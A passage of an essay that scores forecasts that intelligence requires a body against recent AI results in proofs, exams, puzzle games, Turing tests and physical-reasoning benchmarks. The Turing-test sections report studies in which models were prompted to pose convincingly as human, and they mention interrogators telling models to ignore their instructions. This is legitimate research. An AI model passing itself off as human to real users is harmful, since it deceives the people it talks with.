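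The Riemann proof is more useful against a different suspicion, that people notice only the famous problems that happen to suit computers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it was reasonable to raise this suspicion about the earlier results. Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was different because it was the challenge people had most often named in advance. They had named it as a warning sign of dangerous AI, however, not as a test of whether machines need bodies.

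De Toffoli and Duede raise a philosophical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. By that definition, 17 million lines of code fall short, at least until somebody explains them. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, made a similar observation in October, when humans appeared to have understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs so far. But the objection doesn't apply to the Erdős disproof, which nine mathematicians read and accepted, or to the Olympiad proofs, which experts graded line by line. It also concerns what mathematics is for, whereas the forecast that perception and movement must come first was about what a machine without a body can work out.

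### Breadth of knowledge

Mathematics and programming may be unusually easy for these systems, because a computer can often check the answers during training. Williams raised the possibility that models able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could still struggle with other tasks, such as planning a wedding. Judging these systems' reasoning in general requires evidence from other subjects.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt at that. Its roughly 2,500 questions come from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and each has a short answer that can be marked right or wrong. Phan and colleagues threw out questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, so the low early scores were partly a product of the design. The best model in the paper got 8 percent on the full set. DeepSeek's R1, which handles only text, did about as well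 on the questions without pictures.

By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is multimodal and could use tools, so the score reflects skill at finding and combining information as well as what the model had learned in training. The questions had also been in circulation for almost two years. The makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran that set on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 68 percent.

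Hardly anyone could answer a tenth of these questions outside their own field. The exam is strong evidence about the knowledge part of "expert knowledge and application" but weaker evidence about application, since a short answer doesn't show whether a model could run a dig or manage a patient over several weeks. This result should surprise Brooks's defenders least, because expertise of this kind is only a few centuries old and people wrote most of it down.

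### Learning by acting

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the models are drawing on what people have already worked out. A better test of Brooks's position would put a system somewhere new, give it no instructions, and see whether it could find its way by trying things.

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 (2026) for roughly this purpose. It consists of small turn-based games played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to press buttons, watch what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge and rely on simple notions such as objects, shapes and counting. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored below 1 percent.

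That result would have been good evidence for the view that intelligence has to be built on perception and action. Models that could solve Olympiad problems failed at a game that an ordinary person picks up in minutes. Eight months later, according to the ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. The 100 percent score reflects both the model and the software around it, so the standard scores are the fairer comparison. They still show a gap between the models and people, but most of the original gap closed without anyone giving a model a body.

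Both systems are multimodal models working as software agents, so their success doesn't refute all of Brooks's view. A model playing an unfamiliar game is arguably situated in the game, as Brooks wanted robots to be situated in the world. Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics was "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores support his claim that it isn't necessary.

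### Mathematics as bodily metaphor

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez set out a theory that seems to imply that mathematics, of all subjects, should have been impossible for a machine without a body.

Lakoff and Núñez start from the finding that babies can tell one, two and three things apart. They argue that people build everything beyond that by metaphor, using the structure of things they do with their bodies. Putting two piles of stones together gives addition, and taking stones away gives subtraction. Piles are less helpful with zero, and useless for negative numbers. Walking along a path deals with both, because zero becomes the place where you start and negative numbers lie behind you. Further metaphors join these ideas to each other, as when we treat numbers as points on a line. Lakoff and Núñez propose that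 we understand infinity by imagining that an endless process, such as counting, has a final result.

This theory is about how people come to have mathematical ideas. It contains no forecast about machines, so it cannot be scored as one. Lakoff and Núñez knew that one can calculate without understanding, since the procedure for adding long numbers works on written numerals and requires no idea of what a number is. Their theory could be entirely true of people even if a machine reaches the same theorems some other way.

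We can derive a forecast from it, though we shouldn't count the result against the authors. If mathematical concepts come from moving and handling things, a system that has done neither should be noticeably weak where those concepts matter most, in geometry and in anything involving limits or continuous motion. The text-only DeepSeek model's geometry results are evidence against this, as are the Erdős and Navier–Stokes results for multimodal systems. One reason may be that the metaphors are in the language. We write that a sequence *approaches* a limit and that a curve *passes through* a point, and a model trained on such sentences can learn the pattern without ever having moved.

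A subtler version of the forecast is that a mind without a body would do mathematics in a strange way. There is slight evidence for this from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture. She read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release and told Aaronson, her husband, that its central construction was "some alien craziness". But she also complained that the paper was horribly written and full of irrelevant citations, so the proof may seem strange because it is poorly explained. Developers reward these models for correct proofs, and much less for proofs that a person can follow. The Riemann proof looks less alien on closer inspection. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with the help of several AI models, restates it in terms of classical number theory and lists the published results it uses, although thirteen of the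 guide's steps still have no written proof outside Lean. Until mathematicians have studied more of this work, nobody can say whether the ideas are foreign or just badly explained.

### Verdicts on the narrow reading

The forecast that reasoning must be built on perception and movement failed. One text-only model matched the best students in contest mathematics, and another matched the best human competitors in contest programming. Multimodal models without bodies have since settled open problems. The forecast fails even if these models borrowed experience from people with bodies, because it was about the system's own perception and movement.

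**The forecast that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning stands.** Robots still lag behind, as Brooks and Moravec expected, though they could catch up. I would be more careful with Brooks's claim that reasoning would be "rather simple". Today's models needed trillions of words and enormous amounts of computing, but Brooks was describing only a creature that could already get about in the world. Because these models skipped that stage, we can't use them to judge whether he was right.

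**This evidence does not yet settle Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis as a whole.** Besides proofs, programs and exam answers, the narrow reading covers holding a conversation as a person would and answering questions about how ordinary objects behave. The effects of not having a body should appear in those last two tasks.

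## Scoring the forecast that only a being with a human life could pass the Turing test

One might expect a machine without a body to give itself away when it chats by text about food, childhood or sore feet. The best-known way to test this is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which claims to be the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

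The psychologist Robert French predicted in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that a computer would fail the Turing test, if the interrogator ran it rigorously, unless the computer had "experienced the world as we humans had". He thought the machine would need a body very like ours, with eyes and hands in the same places, and a life among people. He also described how to catch a machine that lacked these things, which gives us a criterion for scoring his forecast.

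French did not think intelligence requires a human body. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) explains this view with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test. French thought anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but that a very intelligent machine could likewise fail for not being human enough. His forecast about the test could therefore be right even if Dreyfus and Brooks were wrong that intelligence needs a body.

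### How to catch the machine

French proposed asking what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people build up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. A question such as where the Eiffel Tower is can instead be answered from a database. Examples of subcognitive questions are whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a newly mown lawn, and how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or banana splits as medicine, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most people can answer at once, and people from the same culture tend to give similar answers.

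Some of the questions use invented words. "Flugly" is a terrible name for a glamorous film actress but a rather good one for a child's teddy bear. According to French, the word faintly calls up "ugly", "snugly" and "cuddly", and the context determines which association is strongest. No dictionary lists the word, so the machine can't look it up.

Other questions require a small experiment on one's own body. In one, a person presses their palms together, folds down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and tries to part the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A person can find this out by trying, but French thought a machine without hands would need a complete theory of the hand's muscles. He also asked people whether holding a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup, a slap on the backside, cold water on the head or a foot waking up after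 being asleep. Everyone chose the foot.

The interrogator prepares a long list of such questions before the test; in 1990 French suggested fifty to a hundred. She puts them to a fairly large random sample of the population that the human contestant will come from. The distribution of their answers is the human profile. During the test she asks both candidates the same questions and declares that the human is the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile. French wrote that, with enough questions, she will always identify a computer that hasn't lived a human life.

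French argued that a machine has no other way to get the associations. A programmer could poll people and type in some of the answers, but an interrogator could always invent more questions. French did not consider a program that learns the associations from an enormous amount of human writing.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Peter Turney answered a sample of French's own rating questions with a program that used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. The program relied on statistics about how often words appeared near each other. The demonstration was small and far from a full Turing test, but it showed that ordinary text contains some of the associations French thought people could learn only from experience.

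### A flaw in French's rule

French didn't say how to measure closeness. A simple method is to take each candidate's distance from the average answer, square it and add up the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Question (rated 1 to 10) | Average in the poll | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of freshly baked bread | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Smell of a wet bath towel | 3 | 2 | 4 |
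| Dry leaves as hiding places | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Banana splits as medicine | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Flugly" as a film actress's name | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum of squared distances** | | **12** | **5** |

The interrogator declares B to be the human. But suppose B is a machine whose answers are always one point off the average, and A is a person who spent every autumn as a child hiding in piles of leaves. The person then loses because their childhood made their answers less typical.

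Asking more questions need not help. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers to a typical question, a randomly chosen person will on average be a squared distance of σ² from the mean. A machine that misjudges the mean by *b* points, and whose answers also vary randomly with variance *v*, will be at *b*² + *v*. Over a long list of questions, the rule picks the machine whenever

*b*² + *v* < σ²

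If σ is 2 points, the person scores about 4 per question. A machine that is consistently wrong by 1.5 points scores 2.25 and wins, and a longer list of questions makes the misidentification more certain. The machine can therefore pass without human experience if it predicts the average person's answers more closely than one actual person's answers match them.

An interrogator could fix the rule by also rejecting any candidate suspiciously close to the average. The machine would then have to add quirks. With *b* at 1.5, random variation with a variance of 1.75 would bring it to exactly the human figure of 4. The interrogator could then check whether the quirks fit together as one person's would, which would make the test much harder to pass. French did not ask for this check, but it is consistent with what he wanted.

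### Harnad's pen pal and Harnad's robot

French was arguing partly against Harnad, who thought the Turing test needed to be harder. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) sets out a series of tests. T2 uses text alone. T3 adds everything people do with their bodies, so to pass, a machine must be a robot that behaves indistinguishably from a person among people and objects. Two further levels require the machine to match us internally, but Harnad thought T3 was enough. French replied that T3 was unnecessary because careful typed questions could already reveal that a machine had no body.

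Harnad's T2 is much harder than the usual Turing test. He pictured a pen pal who can write to many people for a lifetime without giving any of them grounds for suspicion. He said that fooling 70 percent of people once was scientifically meaningless. His level below T2 covers "toy" models, which reproduce only a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. He wrote that all research on modelling the mind was still at the toy level and would remain there "for the foreseeable future".

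Harnad thought that a machine without robotic abilities could not pass T2, because he believed that the ability to write sensibly about real things draws on the ability to deal with them. But he called this an empirical hypothesis that was "not necessarily correct", and said that if a pure symbol system did pass T2, he would deny that it had a mind. His forecast about ability is therefore separate from the one about minds, and only the first can be scored here.

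He suggested that someone might catch such a machine by enclosing a photograph with a letter and asking about the blue object in the picture, which he thought would baffle a computer without senses. Multimodal models now answer such questions routinely. They receive a digital photograph as a list of numbers, so they need no camera, though enclosing the object itself would still expose a computer without senses.

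### Five minutes with a stranger

The most careful evidence that language models can pass a standard Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

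Some of the models got only a basic prompt, which said that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules.

| Machine | Prompt | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
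|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | Rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

If interrogators had just been guessing, each machine would have scored about 50 percent, so ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't. LLaMA's result is the more useful one here, despite its lower score, because interrogators couldn't distinguish this text-only model from a person.

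GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent means that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each candidate with their own idea of what a person is like, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. French's rule has the same weakness, because it compares candidates with a polled average, which a machine can also fit better than a real person does.

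The persona made a large difference. One could object that a shy teenager is an easy part to play, since nobody expects long or well-informed answers. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected similarly to an earlier two-person version of the experiment. They compared its prompts to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose persona as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy may have earned it extra tolerance. Jones and Bergen reply that any program needs some instructions, and that the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The objection hardly matters for French's forecast, because French said a machine would need a childhood, which a prompt to use slang can't provide.

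The interrogators' choice of questions matters more. In half of the games they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, which are roughly the topics on which French expected a machine to fail. Yet interrogators who asked about human experiences or the weather were among the least likely to get the answer right. Those who typed something bizarre, or told the model to ignore its instructions, did best. Jones and Bergen suggest that human experiences are easy for models to imitate because their training text contains many descriptions of things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also note that the most successful tactics were rare and that the people who used them may have been better interrogators anyway.

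### Longer and stricter tests

The five-minute limit is a convention. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing mentioned five minutes and a 70 percent rate of correct identification in a prediction about computers around the year 2000, not in his rules for the game. Short tests favour the machine because the interrogator has less evidence. In an online game of two-minute chats played by over 1.5 million people, players recognised a bot only 60 percent of the time.

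Jones and Bergen therefore repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 passed for the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMA in 56 percent, against 17 percent for ELIZA. All the interrogators this time came from Prolific. In the five-minute games with Prolific interrogators, LLaMA had passed 65 percent of the time and ELIZA 27 percent. Both rates were about ten points lower in the longer games, which suggests that the extra time helped the interrogators, but they still did no better than chance against LLaMA.

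Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit and with the players supervised in separate rooms. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified the machine, in about 14 minutes on average. The team also ran the party game that Turing had used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman, because Turing had asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man. In that game, only 16 of 37 interrogators were right.

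Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other models passed because of time limits. Their data give this little support, since longer games were no more likely to end in a correct answer. The model and its prompt are a more likely reason for the different result. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its prompt required formal language and no more than two sentences per answer, but also human-style grammatical mistakes. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's experiment when it had only the basic prompt. Temtsin and colleagues therefore showed that one model failed with one prompt, which is compatible with other models passing.

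A Finnish experiment from May 2026 removed the time limit and used a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail because its training text contains much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also let the model write its own persona prompt. Games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

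Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' reasons into types. One type, close to French's idea, was signs that a respondent had a body and senses and was in a particular place. Judges relied on such signs in 14 assessments and were wrong as often as they were right. Those who relied on memories, feelings and personal tastes did slightly better than chance. Language was the worst guide. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice, because it was usually the model that wrote that way.

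Thirty-six games are too few to show that the judges had no advantage. Given the spread of the results, their true accuracy could be about two-thirds, and the 14 assessments about bodies are an even smaller sample. The model also received the approximate length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that language models pass only because interrogators run out of time.

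The best evidence for French's view comes from an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe. In that 2025 test, the model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. General chat between strangers seldom goes into this kind of detail, but climbers know what to ask each other, much as French's interrogator would after preparing her questions.

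Machines are also easier to detect by voice than by text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and speak, human evaluators were right 73 percent of the time. Harnad's T3 requires a robot, which is much more than speech, and Temtsin and colleagues knew of no technology that could pass it.

### Did anyone question the machines rigorously?

None of these experiments met French's condition, mainly because the interrogators were unprepared. They made up their questions as they went along, and nobody had polled other people to find out what a normal answer would be. Time was not the main obstacle, since French himself had kept his list short in the spirit of Turing's five minutes. Jones and Bergen allowed 300 characters per message, enough for all thirteen of the smells that French listed in 2000. In the fifteen-minute games, the typical conversation had 22 messages, about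 half of them from the interrogator, which is enough for a hundred ratings. The Finnish judges had far longer, but the typical judge asked only five questions.

Using French's own questions now would also be unfair to the interrogator. His papers have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on the answers, such as that ring fingers won't separate and that the name Flugly suits a teddy bear. A proper trial needs unpublished questions.

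### What text teaches about the senses

Psychologists have compared models with people on large sets of ratings, so we can still ask how close a model would come to French's profile. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds from verbal or numerical descriptions alone. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six areas and reproduced the colour wheel, in which red runs through purple to blue and back round to red.

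*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) covered many more words and found clearer limits. It used 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The other eleven measured how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions of the hands, legs, mouth and other parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions as the people and correlated each model's average ratings with the human averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked all the words in the same order as people did.

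| Scales | GPT-3.5 (median correlation) | GPT-4 (median correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Both models had correlations above 0.9 for pleasantness, but for actions of the feet and legs the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. French would have predicted this pattern, with the largest errors where the body matters most. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises the 2025 version of the study in the same way.

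Another of Xu and colleagues' comparisons is closer to French's test, because there a machine competes with one person and not with the average. They checked whether a single run of a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. Both models did on most of the emotional scales. GPT-4 also did for sight, touch, taste, sensations inside the body and actions of the hands and arms, but it fell short on hearing, smell and actions of the other body parts. An interrogator would therefore have been wise to ask about smells, as French suggested, although how strongly one experiences something by smell differs from how nice it smells.

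Xu and colleagues think GPT-4 improved because it had also learned from images. The gains were largest on the scales most related to sight, including the visual scale, where its correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. But OpenAI had changed much else between the two models, and Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over text-only models was not specific to vision. GPT-4 also improved on touch, although it has no sense of touch.

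Developers can also teach a model the missing associations directly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' performance by training them on some of the human sensory ratings. French had foreseen that someone might poll people and put the answers into a machine, but he thought it hopeless because the possible questions never run out. His argument is good against a list of stored answers, but weaker against a network that can generalize from examples to new cases.

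Newer models have not closed every gap with people. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 of them by asking for the properties of abstract concepts, as psychologists do with people. People often mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations, and the models' answers differed from theirs by a large and consistent margin. An interrogator might therefore do better to ask for lists of associations than for ratings, though the models in an actual Turing test would be trying to sound like a particular person.

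### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen show how much one can learn about a missing sense from other people's words. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born blind understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations.

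So language conveyed the general understanding better than the individual facts. The reverse may well be true of a language model, which has read thousands of times that bananas are yellow. Blind people, like Madeleine, the blind woman whose case Dreyfus discussed, have bodies, so their understanding doesn't show that a machine without one would learn as much. It does show that a person can understand a kind of experience without having had it. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) treats this as normal for everybody, since people acquire concepts partly through their senses and partly through language alone.

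A blind person would also do badly in French's test if the interrogator asked enough about colours, and someone without a sense of smell would fail questions about smells. French accepted this and said the same of people from other cultures. Failing his test therefore doesn't matter for the narrow reading of general intelligence, since we don't doubt that a blind adult can hold a conversation.

### Verdicts on French and Harnad

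**French's 1990 forecast failed.** French said that nothing could pass the Turing test unless it had lived in the world as people do, and he did not make this depend on a special procedure. He argued that any reasonable set of questions would include subcognitive ones, so an ordinary interrogator who asked enough of them would identify the machine. Text-only LLaMA passed after both five and fifteen minutes, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed in games of half an hour or more.

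**French's 2000 forecast has not been refuted, but the argument for it has failed.** It requires rigorous questioning, and none of the experiments above used prepared questions and a profile of human answers compiled by polling. A skilled interrogator with a hundred new questions about smells, sore muscles and the insides of mouths might still catch today's models. But French held that a machine could get the right associations only by living a human life, and models have learned a great many of them from text. His rule for choosing the human would also favour a machine that had learned the average human answers well enough.

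**Harnad's statement about toy models held.** He gave no date, but a fair reading of "foreseeable" is a decade or two, and for most of that time no program could keep up a general conversation. Harnad was as surprised as anyone when language models began to do so.

**Harnad's hypothesis that T2 requires robotic ability has not been refuted.** T2, a lifelong correspondence with many people, is far more demanding than an hour with one stranger, and no machine has existed long enough to attempt it. But the models' performance so far makes the hypothesis less likely than it seemed in 2001.

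## Scoring the forecast that words alone cannot teach how physical things behave

Text-only models should have gaps in what they know about ordinary objects, because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a matchbook is too small to cover a face. Researchers call this reporting bias. Two psychologists designed an experiment in 2000 that can reveal such gaps, and other researchers have since repeated it on newer models.

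The experiment is about affordances, J. J. Gibson's word for the uses an object offers to a particular kind of body. A chair offers a seat to a person but not to an elephant. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that models can learn many affordances because people write about them. Uses that nobody has written about are harder to learn.

### Newspapers and matchbooks

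Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, wrote 18 short scenarios, each with three possible endings, and tried to think of uses for objects that they had rarely or never seen. In one scenario, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski-mask to cover his face. In another, Marissa forgot her pillow when she went camping, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. Twenty-four students rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 for virtual nonsense to 7 for completely sensible.

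Glenberg and Robertson compared the students with Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a well-known statistical model of word meaning. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of passages, then compresses the counts into a list of about 400 numbers per word. It represents a sentence by the average of its words' lists. To measure how well two sentences fit together, it takes the cosine of the angle between their lists **u** and **v**:

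cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Glenberg and Robertson worded the scenarios so that LSA gave the workable and unworkable endings almost identical scores. The table gives averages over all 18 scenarios. The "key words" are the purpose and the object, such as "face" and "newspaper". The ratings come from students who judged sensibility first.

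| Ending | Example | LSA: fit with the story | LSA: fit between key words | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | Newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | Matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | Ski-mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

In a second experiment, Glenberg and Robertson used every object both ways, to answer the objection that a matchbook is just a sillier thing to mention than a newspaper. In one example, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She might raise her broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, or kneel to scrape beer stains off a floor tile. Swapping the tiles makes both sentences odd. Students rated the sensible versions 5.34 on average and the swapped ones 2.25, while LSA again scored them almost equally.

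A third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table has one short leg, and she notices a pile of hardcover books. Students then read, "She booked the leg." They explained such sentences as intended 96 percent of the time after a suitable story, but only 13 percent of the time when the story gave the character no reason to prop anything up.

Glenberg and Robertson concluded that LSA was a poor model of meaning, but they also argued that no system of ungrounded symbols could, even in principle, do what the students did. That broader claim is the forecast to score. They counted neural-network models of memory among such systems, and wrote that none of them could tell the newspaper from the matchbook.

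They considered a program that reasons from stored facts. With enough facts, it could connect almost any object to any purpose. For example, a matchbook is made of cardboard, people recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face. They thought marking some steps as unlikely wouldn't help, because context can always make an unlikely step reasonable. Snapping a pencil or piercing a tennis ball ruins it, but half a pencil pushed through a tennis ball makes a usable spinner for a board game.

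This is a difficulty for a program that gives each fact a fixed weight. LSA had a similar weakness, because it gave a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. But the argument doesn't rule out a network that learns to adjust how it treats each word based on the words around it, as later language models do.

### The same scenarios in 2022

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the 18 scenarios to three neural networks that had learned from text alone: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured each model's surprisal at the object's name. Surprisal is the penalty −log *p* used in training, here with logarithms to base 2, and it rises as the probability *p* that the model assigns to the word falls.

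Surprisal in BERT and RoBERTa didn't differ reliably between workable and unworkable objects. In GPT-3 it did, and was higher for drying one's feet with a pair of glasses than with a shirt. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights as either of the others and had learned from far more text. Its surprisal didn't differ reliably between shirts and towels, although people associate towels much more strongly with drying, so it probably reflected more than which words tend to occur together.

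Jones and colleagues then collected new ratings from 123 students. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 percent of the variation in these ratings, while whether an ending was workable explained 34 percent. They concluded that GPT-3 captured only about a third of the effect, and that people use something beyond the statistics of words. They added that this could be a body, but could equally be deliberate reasoning or innate knowledge.

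Surprisal probably understates what GPT-3 had learned. It depends on how likely a writer is to mention a shirt at that point, and a writer who knows a shirt would work may still rarely mention one.

This result falsified Glenberg and Robertson's forecast. GPT-3, which had no senses or body, distinguished workable from unworkable uses in their own scenarios, though much less well than people did. The scenarios could have been in its training data, since Glenberg and Robertson had posted their materials on a university website. But those materials contain the workable and unworkable endings equally often, so memorising them wouldn't by itself have made the workable ones more probable.

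### A stone, a hairpin and a hamburger bun

Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones described some of GPT-3's mistakes in a 2023 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning the coals of a barbecue, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work in a fast-food restaurant.

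GPT-4 got all three questions right. This is weak evidence of progress, because random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Glenberg and Jones had also picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so almost any other model would have looked better on them. They couldn't repeat the full analysis because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time.

They then wrote a new question, asking whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off. GPT-4 wrongly chose the cup. A cup without a bottom is a tube, but a light bulb is closed at both ends, so cutting one off leaves the other closed. The question is clever because cups hold water in nearly every text that mentions them.

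Glenberg and Jones thought that a model without arms and hands can't work out affordances for itself, and "can only fake them" if it has come across something similar in text. Interpreted loosely, this claim could never be proved wrong, since almost any success resembles something on the internet. It can be tested with new questions whose answers don't follow from the usual associations between words.

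### Questions that the models have not read

Like French's questions, Glenberg and Jones's are online with their answers, so newer models may simply know them.

PIQA, which Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People got 95 percent right and the best models of the time about 77 percent. GPT-3 later scored about 82 percent, but OpenAI found that 29 percent of the questions overlapped with its training text. Without them, the score fell by about three points. A much smaller model, which could memorise far less, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the overlapping questions were easier. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of GPT-3's score. Text-only models have improved slowly on PIQA since then, and the base model behind DeepSeek's R1 scored about 85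 percent.

*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) went further by using problems written from scratch. In each problem, the usual tool for a job is missing, and the solver has to choose a substitute that people don't normally associate with that job, such as a table tennis bat for digging a hole. This requires considering properties such as weight, solidity and flatness. GPT-4o did about as well as people when the prompt told it to reason step by step, while the older, text-only GPT-3.5 did much worse. Extra wrong options made the task harder for both people and models. Showing the objects as pictures instead of naming them made little difference to GPT-4o's performance.

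The largest set of new questions is *Global PIQA* (2025), which 335 researchers wrote by hand in more than 100 languages. Its lead author, Tyler Chang, also worked on the 2022 repeat of Glenberg and Robertson's experiment. Leading models did well overall, and Google reported about 93 percent accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro. But accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little written text.

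Models make more errors about how physical things behave in languages with less text to learn from. This suggests that the errors come from a lack of text rather than a lack of hands. A toothpick works the same way everywhere, so if having no hands were the cause, models should do about equally badly in every language. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may also misread a question in a language it knows poorly.

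Models have more trouble when a question hides a physical fact behind a distraction. *SimpleBench* (2024) mixes questions of this kind with others about social situations, and its makers keep most of them private. In a published example, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is frying. The question gives enough numbers to calculate how many she added, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because they have melted. People averaged 84 percent, and the best model at launch scored 42 percent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76 percent in November 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

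Glenberg and Jones's claim that a model needs arms and hands to work out affordances has therefore failed too, at least for questions posed in words. Whether text alone is enough to match people is less certain, because GPT-3.5 fell short on the new problems and the best results come from models that have also learned from images. The weaker claim that a model needs images to reach human level has not been refuted, but a model can learn from images without having a body.

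### Dreyfus and the dog in the window

Dreyfus had supplied his own test in the sentences about Mary and the dog in the window, where a reader has to work out what "it" refers to.

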